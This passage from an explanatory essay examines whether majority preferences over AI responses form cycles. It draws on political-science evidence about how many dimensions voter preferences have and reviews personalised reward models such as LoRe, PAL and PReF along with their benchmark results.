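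Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2025). Their General Preference Model computes each response's numbers from its text, so comparing K responses takes K passes through the network, whereas a network that takes both responses as input would need a pass for every pair. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the General Preference Model was up to 5.6 percentage points more accurate than a Bradley–Terry model. It also learned cyclic preferences that Zhang and colleagues constructed by judging different pairs of responses on different criteria. A model that gives each response a single score does about as well as guessing on these preferences.

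Neither result shows that people's preferences are cyclic. RewardBench pairs one better response with one worse response for each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three responses. The higher accuracy must come from something else, such as the extra numbers making the model easier to train. The other test used data that the researchers had constructed to contain cycles.

Nash learning, which trains a model to win comparisons against any rival policy, uses pairwise preferences of this kind directly. When the list of responses is short and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is given by a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn later developed. In the group of five, this rule always picks A, the Condorcet winner. Open-ended text has too many possible responses to list, so developers approximate the solution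 by training the model against versions of itself. Exact copies of a response do not affect the outcome, but near copies can, as Halpern and colleagues point out. When there is a Condorcet winner and the Borda rule also ranks it first, training on a reward model without the penalty would lead to the same response. Much of the practical value of Nash learning therefore depends on how often pooled scores and majorities favour different responses.

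### Evidence of cycles in judgments of AI responses

There is little direct evidence that majorities form cycles over AI responses, partly because the usual datasets could not reveal them. Many contain only one pair of responses per prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at once, but one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle. A majority cycle would appear only if several people judged the same three responses.

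MT-Bench comes closer. Its public data contain about 3,300 expert votes on six models' answers to 80 two-turn questions. The six models form 15 pairs for each of the 160 turns, which gives 2,400 possible comparisons and an average of about 1.4 votes per comparison.

With so few votes, cycles often appear by chance. If people have no overall preference among three responses and each pair gets one vote, two of the eight equally likely results are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 25%. The chance is still 22% if a real order exists and 60% of people prefer the first response to the second, 60% the second to the third, and 69% the first to the third. These shares fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so every cycle in such data would be noise. With the same shares and 101 votes per pair, the chance would be below 0.1%.

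Dong and colleagues' results on MT-Bench do not show that real cycles exist either. Their measure of leftover disagreement would be positive if a few votes were inconsistent by chance, or if people disagreed along one feature, as in the example with lengths.

Strong cycles are probably rare. Responses often differ in quality, and most people rank a response lower if it contains a factual error or fails to follow instructions. When people disagree along one shared feature, such as length, majority cycles cannot occur if each person's preferences are single-peaked.

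When people have no features in common, cycles may be frequent but weak. Liu and colleagues' theorem counts any cycle, however narrow its majorities. If 1,000 people rank responses at random, a typical majority is between 51% and 52%. Giving all the responses equal scores then adds about 0.0005 to the loss per comparison, roughly a hundredth of what it adds for the two-thirds cycle. These scores fit the pooled data almost perfectly but give no information about what any of the 1,000 people would choose.

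Consistent rankings also limit how strong a cycle can be. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". The shares of people who agree with the three statements therefore add up to at most 200%. The two-thirds cycle reaches this limit, so a cycle in which all three majorities are larger than two-thirds would require some people to have cyclic preferences themselves.

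People sometimes make cyclic choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1954, Kenneth May reported asking 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The students preferred the first to the second by 39 votes to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. These majorities add up to 129 votes, but 62 people with consistent rankings could contribute at most 124, so some students must have made cyclic choices. Seventeen did. Without them, the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking, with the second partner first.

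Readers could make similar choices between AI responses that trade accuracy against tone and brevity, since they may focus on a different quality in each pair. But the students chose only once per pair, so some of their inconsistency may have been wavering between close options. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined well-known experiments on cyclic choice and found that nearly all the data fitted people whose rankings are consistent at any moment but change over time. Researchers would need to show the same people the same three AI responses many times to distinguish such wavering from a stable cycle.

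## Elections and opinion surveys: do voters fit on a few axes?

Researchers have few repeated judgments of the same AI responses, but they have two centuries of recorded votes in legislatures, large collections of ranked ballots and decades of opinion surveys. Political preferences appear to have more dimensions in some of these records than in others. One axis predicts most votes in the US Congress, but it fits fewer than 3% of the complete rankings in two Irish elections and accounts for about a seventh of the variation in Americans' answers about policy.

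### Votes in legislatures

In the early 1980s Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, a method that places members of Congress in a space using only their recorded yes and no votes, known as roll calls. It treats each roll call as a choice between two points, one for the policy that follows if the bill passes and one for the policy that follows if it fails. In one dimension, a legislator at distance d from one of these points values it at

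β·exp(−½·w²·d²)

plus a random error. Here w is the weight of the dimension, and β sets how strongly position influences votes compared with chance. The value follows a bell curve, so a legislator who is far from both policies is almost indifferent between them.

At the start, neither the legislators nor the policies have known positions, so the program estimates them in turns.

1. It places legislators who often vote together near each other.
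2. It holds the legislators still and finds the two points for each roll call that make the recorded votes most probable.
3. It holds the roll calls still, moves each legislator to the position that best explains that person's votes, and adjusts β.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the positions barely change.

On a line, the midpoint between a roll call's two policies then separates the predicted yes votes from the predicted no votes.

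Poole and Rosenthal found that a one-dimensional model correctly classifies about 83% of the individual votes cast in Congress between 1789 and 1985, and a two-dimensional model about 85%. Guessing that everyone votes with the majority would get about two thirds right, so the one-dimensional model removes roughly half of the errors left by that guess. In recent Congresses, one dimension correctly classifies more than 90% of votes. The second dimension mattered most in the middle of the twentieth century, when civil rights divided northern and southern Democrats.

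One axis can classify most votes correctly even when a second dimension matters just as much. Suppose legislators are spread evenly in all directions around a centre, and each roll call divides them along a line through the centre at a random angle. A single axis would still classify 75% of the votes correctly, with accuracy ranging from 50% when the dividing line runs along the axis to 100% when the line is perpendicular to it. Adding a second axis would raise the score to 100% in this example, but it adds only about two points in Congress. That small gain is better evidence for one dimension than the 83% score is.

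Roll calls record how legislators voted on the bills that reached them, and parties influence both the votes and the bills. If every member obeyed the party leadership, one axis with the two parties at opposite ends would classify every party-line vote correctly, whatever the members privately wanted. Masket and Noel placed 104 California legislators and their districts on a common scale and found only six legislators who were less extreme than their districts. We would expect this result if members vote the party line in districts whose voters do not share it.

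Leaders of the majority party can also keep a bill from reaching a vote if it would split their own members. In 1992 James Snyder showed that when committees control which bills go forward, roll calls can look one-dimensional even though legislators' preferences have several dimensions. The fit of NOMINATE is therefore good evidence that one number summarises how a member votes on the bills that parties put forward, but it is not evidence of how well that number would predict the member's opinion of a policy that no party has taken up.

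### Ranked ballots

Irish voters rank candidates in order of preference, so their ballots allow a direct test of single-peakedness. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, used ballots from two Dublin constituencies in the 2002 general election. They kept only the voters who ranked every candidate and searched for the order of candidates under which the largest number of these rankings are single-peaked.

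They then repeated the search with two axes. Their definition requires a voter to prefer candidate a to candidate b only when a lies between b and the voter's favourite on both axes. They also tried ignoring a few candidates on each ballot, choosing different ones for different voters.

| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Complete rankings | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Fit the best single axis | 2.9% | 0.4% |
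| Fit the best pair of axes found | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| Fit the pair, ignoring one candidate per voter | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| Fit the pair, ignoring three candidates per voter | 100% | 99.5% |

A single axis fails to fit many voters, not just a few eccentric ones. In Dublin West, at least 35 axes are needed for every voter to fit one of them, and the search used 447. For every voter to fit the same axis, some would have to ignore all but two of the nine candidates. Including voters who ranked only some candidates raises the share who fit a single axis to about 6% in each constituency, partly because a short ranking has fewer ways to break the rule.

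The rankings are still far from random. One axis allows only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings of nine candidates, so it would fit about three of 3,800 random ballots. Even the best of the 181,440 possible axes would fit only about a dozen, compared with the 109 ballots that fit in Dublin West. But the structure that voters share does not determine a complete ranking. One likely reason is that Irish parties often run several candidates in a constituency, and left–right position is little help in predicting how a voter will order candidates from the same party.

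The large improvement with two axes comes partly from an easier test. Suppose we divide nine candidates into a group of five and a group of four. The first axis lists the five and then the four, while the second lists the four and then the five, with the same order inside each group. A candidate then lies between two others on both axes only if all three belong to the same group. The axes therefore restrict only how voters rank the candidates in their favourite's group, and 22% of all possible rankings fit. A similar pair of axes for 12 candidates allows more than 4%. Two-thirds of the Irish ballots fit, which is a much higher share, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears because many random ballots would also fit.

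Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the two-dimensional condition predicts less and call their findings preliminary. They also note that two-dimensional ideal-point models fitted the same ballots well in early experiments. Their main sample is also unusual, because only 13% of voters in Dublin West and 8% in Dublin North ranked every candidate.

### Why cycles are rare anyway

Majorities usually have consistent preferences, but Black's theorem cannot explain why if so few voters fit one axis. In a 2014 review of studies covering 265 elections, Adrian van Deemen counted 25 without a Condorcet winner, or about 9%. The rate for elections in general may be lower, since researchers have more reason to write about an election with a cycle. Among more than 180 American ranked-choice elections between 2004 and 2022, Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune found only one without a Condorcet winner, a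 2021 city council race in Minneapolis.

Cycles are also uncommon in polls without parties, so parties arranging candidates from left to right may not be the only reason cycles are rare in elections. Andrew Myers analysed more than 10,000 non-political polls from an online service he runs, where anyone can set up a ranked poll. About 17% of those with at least ten voters had no Condorcet winner, but the share fell to about 2% among polls with at least 100 voters. If people ranked options at random, larger polls would have slightly more cycles.

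A small shared preference is enough to prevent majority cycles in a large group. Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 voters rank three options at random, and the other 10,000 all rank them ABC. The random votes mostly cancel out, leaving a typical margin of about 300 votes in each pairwise contest. The other 10,000 voters therefore decide all three contests, and the majority's ranking is ABC. There is no cycle, even though an axis would predict nothing about how 90% of the voters rank the options.

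Sui and colleagues cite a 2006 book in which Michel Regenwetter and colleagues also found that ballots in real elections rarely satisfy single-peakedness or similar conditions, but majority cycles are almost absent. A lack of cycles is therefore evidence that a group has some overall tendency, but only weak evidence that a few numbers can describe its members.

### Split tickets

With ranked ballots, researchers can test whether any axis fits the voters' rankings. American elections allow a different test, because many candidates' positions can be estimated from roll-call votes before the election. Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, matched candidates' two-dimensional NOMINATE positions with a national survey of how people voted for president, senator and representative in 2000, 2004 and 2008.

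In each of the three races, a straight line separates the Democrat's side of the plane from the Republican's. The three lines create at most seven regions, but a person can vote in eight ways. So for each set of candidates, exactly one combination of votes is impossible for a voter who always chooses the nearer candidate. The researchers can identify that combination without knowing where any voter stands.

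Of 1,549 voters, 50 (3.2%) cast the impossible combination: 28 in 2000, 17 in 2004 and 5 in 2008. Some candidates had never held office and so had no NOMINATE position. For each of them, Henry and Mourifié considered the positions of similar candidates and used the one that produced the fewest violations.

The violation rate of 3.2% is low largely because 1,183 of these people voted for the same party in all three races. When each Republican stands to the right of the Democratic opponent, as was nearly always the case, the model can explain any straight ticket by placing the voter far enough to the left or right. The violations must then come from the 366 people who split their votes, 14% of whom violated the model. If these people had picked at random among the six possible ways to split three votes, about 17% would have cast the impossible combination, so the model did little better than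 chance for the people whose votes could contradict it.

Henry and Mourifié next let each voter weigh and combine the two dimensions differently. For each distribution of weights they tried, they calculated the highest frequency with which each combination of votes could occur. No distribution in their search was compatible with the survey, and they rejected the spatial model at the 99% level.

Adding a term for candidate qualities unrelated to position, such as charisma or competence, made the model compatible with the votes. The smallest term that worked was about as large as the average squared distance between two candidates of the same party, and it was smaller in 2008 than in 2000. Even with this term, voters seemed to give more weight to the liberal–conservative axis than to the second axis, which researchers usually associate with social issues.

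The test rejects a model in which two particular dimensions explain every vote without error. It does not rule out a useful approximate map, or one with different axes. It also assumes that voters see candidates at the positions implied by the candidates' roll-call votes, and that voters report their own votes correctly. More broadly, Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work in which low-dimensional Euclidean models fit poorly even in politics.

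### What people think about policy

Candidates combine positions on many issues, so surveys that ask about each policy separately show more clearly than votes how people's opinions fit together. But if a conservative gives a liberal answer on abortion, it could be a firm personal view or a careless response. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) separated these possibilities using a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice.

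David Broockman surveyed 1,137 Americans in January 2014 and 513 of them again in late February. The questions covered 13 policies, including taxes, health care, immigration and gun control. Each question offered seven options ordered from left to right. The middle option was the current policy, the options on either side of it were the typical positions of the two parties, and the rest were more extreme.

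Lauderdale and colleagues modelled person i's answer to question j at time t as

answer(i, j, t) = b(j)·θ(i) + ν(i, j) + ε(i, j, t)

where θ is the person's position on a single ideological axis and b is how strongly the question depends on it. The term ν is a stable view that the axis does not predict, and ε is whatever changed between the two surveys. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation between people comes from each term. The table gives the results as averages over the questions. Some of the middle figures follow by subtraction.

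| | Ideology | Stable but idiosyncratic | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, one dimension | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| All respondents, two dimensions | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| More politically knowledgeable half | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| Less politically knowledgeable half | 12% | 37% | 51% |

The figures for all respondents imply that someone who knew a person's exact ideology could correctly predict which half of the public that person belongs to on a typical issue about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Predictions based on the person's own answer to the same question a few weeks earlier would be correct about 69% of the time.

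Views on Medicare and taxes depended most on ideology. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were stable, but the ideological axis hardly predicted them. Answers about unions were neither stable nor ideological.

Broockman also surveyed state legislators. On the questions that both groups answered, using one wave of data, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. No party leader was counting votes or controlling the agenda when legislators answered this survey, so their opinions have far more shared structure than the public's even outside the chamber. But ideology left 45% of the variation among legislators unexplained, which supports the suspicion that roll calls make politicians look more one-dimensional than they are.

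Politicians also have professional reasons to learn which positions belong together, and voters who follow politics can learn this from them. This could explain why knowledgeable respondents had more ideological views. The more and less knowledgeable halves of the sample did not share an axis. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other views for less knowledgeable respondents, but among the worst for more knowledgeable ones.

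The exact shares depend on the questions. Reducing the seven options to three (further left, no change and further right) raises the share for ideology to 20%, because people are more consistent about the direction of change than about its size. Lauderdale and colleagues expect answers on obscure issues to be less ideological and less stable. With only two surveys, they could not distinguish careless answers from real changes of mind.

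### The dispute over moderates

Many studies reduce a person's answers to one ideology score and treat people in the middle as moderates. Bafumi and Herron, for example, used roll-call votes and survey answers to place members of Congress, the president and ordinary voters in a single policy space. Broockman (2015) argued in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* that such scores misrepresent what citizens want.

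Suppose policies run from −3 on the left to 3 on the right, and two people state their views on four issues. The first wants 0 on all of them, and the second wants −3, 3, −3 and 3. Both average 0, although the second holds no moderate views. Broockman concluded that a citizen's score measures how consistently that person takes one side. When he compared positions issue by issue, legislators were about as moderate as citizens. The same objection could apply to Masket and Noel's finding that legislators are more extreme than their districts. Broockman also found that on a typical issue only 18% of citizens wanted a policy more moderate than those of both parties.

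Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, replied that most people in the middle really have centrist views. They used surveys from 2012 to 2018 that asked more than 280,000 Americans at least 20 policy questions each, and sorted respondents into three types. "Downsians" answer according to their position on one liberal–conservative axis, "Conversians" have real views that the axis does not explain, and "inattentive" respondents answer as if at random. They classified 73% of people as Downsians, many of them near the centre.

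A true centrist should reject both a very high minimum wage (a conservative answer) and a very low one (a liberal answer). Fowler and colleagues found that pairs of answers about the minimum wage matched their classification of respondents. In voting for the House of Representatives, the respondents they classified as moderates were also four to five times as responsive to candidates' ideology as liberals and conservatives were.

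Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates*, traced the 73% to how the method defines its types. Downsians can be anywhere along a line, but all Conversians must have the same chance of agreeing with any given policy. The Conversian category can therefore hold libertarians, who are conservative on economic issues and liberal on social ones, but not also people with the opposite combination, whom the method tends to classify as Downsian moderates.

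To measure the effect, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated to one another, and mixed them with 10,000 people whose views followed one axis partly or completely. The method classified three quarters of the people with unrelated views as Downsians. In another test, they generated artificial answers that kept the correlations between questions in the real surveys but gave every respondent the same underlying model. The method found about as many Downsians as before, so the 73% is not proof that the public contains separate types. The voting results are harder to dismiss, because the people in Fowler and colleagues' middle group behave differently, whatever their views have in common.

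Part of the disagreement arises because an axis can summarise many answers well but predict any one of them poorly. If ideology accounts for 14% of the variation in each answer and the rest is independent from question to question, it accounts for about 68% of the variation in a person's average over 13 questions, and 87% over 40, because individual quirks cancel out in the average. An ideology score can therefore be reliable and useful for predicting votes between two parties, but a poor guide to what someone wants on immigration.

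Measurement error also makes opinions look less organised than they are. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (Freeze and Montgomery, 2015) argues that scholars have overstated the public's instability and incoherence. Lauderdale and colleagues' results support the claim about instability, since more than half of the variation in their data is stable. They don't support the claim about incoherence, because about three quarters of that stable variation is idiosyncratic.

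The same three researchers use repeated surveys from Britain in their 2026 book, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*. They find that ideology and unstable answers both explain important parts of public opinion, but that idiosyncratic views are also widespread and affect how people vote. They describe electoral politics as highly multidimensional, and therefore volatile, because different people care about different combinations of issues.

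Strength In Numbers (2026), an American politics newsletter, reports that the firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of people to describe their ideal political party in their own words, then had a language model group the answers. Most self-described moderates fell into groups on the left or right, or into groups concerned with the cost of living or opposed to the political system, rather than into centrist ones. Open questions avoid forcing opinions onto a scale that researchers wrote in advance. But a language model told to form groups will form them even where opinions vary continuously, so the survey is better evidence against a single centre than for any particular number of groups.

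### Whether discussion creates a common axis

People might come to share an axis by talking to each other. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in 2013 with data from Deliberative Polls. In these events, organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to question experts and talk in moderated groups. The participants then take the survey again. The topics included energy sources for Texas utilities and whether Australia should become a republic.

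List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common axis. This share generally rose after discussion, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants seem to have moved towards a common view of what they disagreed about. The increase was not just a side effect of consensus, because they did not generally come to agree on the best option.

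Shares of this kind can't be compared with the Irish figures, because short lists are much easier to fit. With three options, a ranking fits an axis unless it puts the middle option last. If we put the option that the fewest people rank last in the middle, at most a third of the group will rank it last, so the best axis always fits at least two thirds of the group.

Comparing answers before and after the event also cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials. The organisers chose a short list of options and gave everyone the same arguments about them, much as parties do for voters during a campaign. The results suggest that people can learn a shared way of comparing options when someone has prepared one or when they have a weekend to work it out together, but someone ranking unrelated options alone has neither advantage.

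## Benchmark experiments: reward models built from a few shared parts

People who judge AI responses have no ready-made list of issues to compare, like the one parties and poll organisers give voters, so researchers try to find the shared features in the judgments themselves. Since 2024, several groups have built reward models that learn a few basis rewards from many people and describe each person by a short list of weights on them. These models often predict simulated users' choices very accurately, but most simulated users are designed to follow a few shared features. With real annotators, the reported gain over a pooled reward model ranges from almost nothing to ten percentage points.

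### The recipe

Most of the methods follow the same steps.

1. Collect comparisons from many people and record who made each one.
2. Train a network that gives every response K scores, the basis rewards, and fit K weights for each person at the same time. A person's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its K scores.
3. Freeze the network.
4. Ask a new person for a few comparisons and fit only that person's K weights.
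5. Use the resulting reward to pick or steer the responses this person receives.

Suppose there are two basis rewards, one for detail and one for plain wording. Response P scores (2, 0) and response Q scores (0, 1.5). A person with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values P at 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and Q at 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. The difference is 0.45, so under the Bradley–Terry model the person prefers Q with probability 0.61.

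Fitting a new person's weights reverses this calculation. If the weights must add up to 1 and w is the weight on detail, P is worth 2w and Q is worth 1.5(1 − w). The person leans towards P only if w is above 0.43, so someone who picks Q probably has a lower w. More comparisons narrow the range of likely values. Because the scores are frozen, this is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and reliable to solve.

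Training the network is harder because the model multiplies the scores by the weights. Doubling every basis reward and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged. If the weights can take any value, a model could also replace "detail" and "plain wording" with their sum and their difference and still predict the same choices. The individual basis rewards may therefore not match anything a person would recognise as a reason.

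### Four versions

In 2025, three groups proposed almost the same formula: Bose, Xiong and colleagues in *LoRe*; Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*; and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, who call their method PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Chen and colleagues had already developed a similar method, PAL, using ideal points.

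| Method | A person's weights | Number of shared parts | Comparisons from a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | 2 to 50, chosen by cross-validation | About 4 to 50 |
| Reward features | Unrestricted | 32 in the main comparisons | 10 to 50 |
| PAL | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | 2 in the main text experiment | 2 to 20 |
| PReF | Unrestricted, with a penalty on large weights | 6 or 8 | 5 to 20 |

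The restrictions affect which tastes a model can represent. If one response beats another on every basis reward, a model with non-negative weights cannot represent anyone who prefers the other. To cover both people who like long answers and people who dislike them, LoRe needs one basis reward that rises with length and another that falls, while PReF can use a single basis reward and give some people a negative weight. But tighter restrictions leave less room for overfitting when a person has made only a few choices.

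LoRe starts from an existing reward model, which turns each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. It keeps that model frozen and learns a linear map from the embedding to the basis rewards. Training minimises the same loss as for an ordinary reward model, but with each person's weighted sum in place of the single pooled score. LoRe averages this loss over each person's comparisons before adding the averages together, so someone who made 200 comparisons counts no more than someone who made four. With five basis rewards and 643 people, LoRe fits about 24,000 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the version of PAL that Bose and colleagues tested.

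PAL comes in two forms. One uses a neural network to map responses into a new space and scores each by its distance from the person's mixture of K prototype ideal points. If the map is linear, the score amounts to one reward that everyone shares plus K basis rewards that each person weights differently. The other form lets the ideal depend on the prompt. Each prototype turns the prompt into a direction, and a response scores well if it points the same way as the person's mixture of these directions. Bose and colleagues show that this form is a special case of LoRe's formula.

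A weighted average of prototypes cannot fall outside the range of the prototypes. If the prototypes are ideal lengths of 1 and 3, no weighted average gives an ideal length of 4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a deployed system could keep learning new prototypes.

Prototypes offer a way around the earlier result that adding people cannot make up for too few comparisons per person. With K prototypes, a new person adds only K − 1 unknowns, and any further answers help determine the shared distance. Chen and colleagues prove that each person then needs a number of comparisons proportional to K instead of D, the size of the embedding. But the theorem requires the number of people to be at least proportional to D², which is about 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so it gives little assurance for datasets with a few hundred annotators.

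### More raters or more comparisons

Barreto and colleagues train an entire language model to produce the basis rewards, which they call reward features. They also calculate how well training data from m raters, with n comparisons each, represent a whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, a given model's average loss on the training data differs from its average loss in the population by at most

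(1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V₁/n + V₂))]

where g = ln(2/δ) and the loss lies between 0 and 1. V₁ is the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and V₂ is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another. More comparisons per rater shrink only the V₁ term. The table gives the bound for a budget of 10,000 comparisons, with δ = 0.05, V₁ = 0.04 and V₂ = 0.01.

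| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Largest likely error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited comparisons from each would lower the bound only from 0.043 to 0.042.

The bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater. This is consistent with the earlier proof that single comparisons cannot reveal how preferences vary, because the bound concerns how accurately the data measure the loss of a given model, which may already contain the right weights for everyone. Finding those weights takes several comparisons from the same person, so a developer needs many raters and more than one comparison from each.

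Barreto and colleagues also point out that if everyone has the same preferences, a personalised model cannot beat the best pooled model and may need more data to match it.

### Choosing the questions

PReF reduces the number of comparisons needed by selecting those that test the direction in which the person's weights are most uncertain, given the answers so far.

Suppose a person has answered four questions about pairs that differ by 2 on detail and not at all on plain wording, and chose the more detailed response twice. The best estimate of the weight on detail is zero. Each answer adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the precision of that weight, where 0.25 is the variance of an even choice. If the penalty on large weights adds 1 to the precision of every weight, the totals are 5 for detail and 1 for plain wording. The uncertainty about a pair that differs by 1 is one over the square root of the precision,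 which is 0.45 for detail and 1 for plain wording. PReF would therefore ask about plain wording next, using two responses written to differ mainly in how plainly they are worded.

In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen in this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that training from a random start gave erratic results. They instead begin with a table of which response each person preferred in each pair, and use a standard matrix factorisation to find its strongest patterns. This works best if many people have judged the same pairs, which is rare in existing datasets.

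### Simulated people

Bose and colleagues simulated 2,000 users on PersonalLLM, the benchmark from the LoCo-RLHF tests. Each user has non-negative weights, which add up to 1, on ten existing reward models and prefers the response with the higher weighted score. Half of the users supplied 45 comparisons each for training. The other half were new users, who supplied nine each so that the methods could fit their weights. The table gives the accuracy on further comparisons by the new users.

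| Method | Users mostly follow one reward model | Intermediate | Users spread their weights most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 86.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.5% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). VPL uses a network to summarise each person's choices instead of fitting weights. Neither VPL nor PAL clearly beat the pooled model for new users in any of the three settings.

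LoRe did much better, but the simulated users follow LoRe's formula, including its restriction on the weights. Other experiments build in similar assumptions.

| Experiment | Source of the choices | What determines them |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe on PersonalLLM | Formula | A weighted average of ten reward models' scores |
| Reward features on UltraFeedback | Formula | Liking or disliking each of 13 features of the text |
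| PAL on summaries | Formula | Length, which most users like and a minority dislike |
| VPL on UltraFeedback | Formula | One of two, or one of four, quality scores |
| PReF on Attributes | GPT-4o playing a role | Two traits from a list of 14 |

The 13 features in Barreto and colleagues' experiment include the response's length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. The model had to learn its own features without being given these. After ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted about 70% of their other choices correctly, and its accuracy improved further with 30 comparisons. In PAL's experiment with summaries, the model reached 92% accuracy on new users with ten comparisons, compared with 55% for a pooled method.

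PReF's Attributes dataset has 84 simulated users, one for each compatible pair of traits such as "concise" and "formal". When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the main directions that PReF had learned, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which match traits used to define the simulated users.

Such experiments can show that a method fails even when its assumptions are true. On Attributes, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85% with 5, 10 and 20 answers from each new user, while PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%. We can't learn from these experiments how often real people's preferences depend on a few shared features, because the designers built that assumption into the simulated users. If each simulated user had liked or disliked every response for an unrelated reason, no method could have predicted their choices on new prompts.

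Benchmark designers also decide how much people disagree. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which all their simulated users agreed. With two users, this left only pairs on which they disagreed, so a pooled model could satisfy only one user on each pair. The pooled model's accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 74.8% for VPL. A pooled model would score much higher on a normal mix of pairs, where people often agree.

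Shenfeld and colleagues tried to make their simulation more realistic with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the responses. Participants rarely judged the same responses, so the researchers used GPT-4o to simulate about 110,000 new choices based on the participants' descriptions of themselves. These choices depend on real people's age, religion, values and wishes for an AI system. But GPT-4o predicted what someone with each profile would prefer, and its predictions may rely on the same few stereotypes for every prompt. Real participants could also have reasons that their profiles do not mention.

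### Real annotators

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM with the participants' own choices, and on TL;DR, a dataset in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. On TL;DR they trained on 20 workers and tested on another 20, who each supplied 50 comparisons to fit their weights. On PRISM they trained on 643 people and tested on another 643, with fewer than four comparisons per person on average. The table gives the accuracy for new people.

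| Method | TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training worker | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training worker | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 60.0% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 62.1% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 66.2% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

The pooled model beat both VPL and PAL on PRISM, and on TL;DR when it had more data. PAL seems to have overfit on PRISM, since it reached 70.8% for the people it had trained on but only 59.0% for new ones.

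LoRe's lead over the pooled model on TL;DR fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the training data grew by half, because the pooled model improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5. Each worker had about 2,000 comparisons available for training, so the lead might have shrunk further if the researchers had used more than 150 per worker.

The ten-point lead on PRISM is the strongest evidence that real people's preferences for AI responses have a shared structure that these methods can use. Four yes-or-no answers can sort people into at most 16 groups, so a gain of this size would have to come from broad differences between people rather than fine ones. LoRe's accuracy for new people also rose steadily as they supplied more comparisons, as we would expect if the weights captured individual preferences.

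Some of the lead may have other causes. The training set contained only about 2,500 comparisons, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each embedding. With so little data, even a pooled linear reward can usually fit every training comparison, so its accuracy on new comparisons depends heavily on details such as when training stops. Bose and colleagues also ran PAL and VPL mostly with settings from the original papers, which used different data.

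On images, by contrast, PAL's improvement over earlier models came from parts of its design other than treating people differently. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, in which people choose between two pictures that an AI system generated from the same prompt. On test pairs that did not overlap with earlier training data, PAL was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a leading pooled model. They report that PAL beat earlier models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal.

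Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way researchers collect such data. Annotators often follow strict written criteria, and a small fraction of them supply a disproportionate share of the choices. People may also mostly agree about which picture fits a prompt better. To create disagreement, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to the pictures and assigned simulated users to groups that prefer red or blue. With as many filtered pairs as original ones, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, against 75.4% for a pooled model.

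Barreto and colleagues used reward models trained on human choices in place of people. They trained on all but one of these reward models and predicted the remaining one's choices from 50 examples, using only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. Reward features predicted choices clearly better than the pooled baseline in many cases and matched it in others. The researchers expect a larger advantage with individual people, because each reward model averages over many annotators. But averaging also removes personal quirks and careless answers, which could make individuals harder to predict than reward models.

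### PReF's study with volunteers

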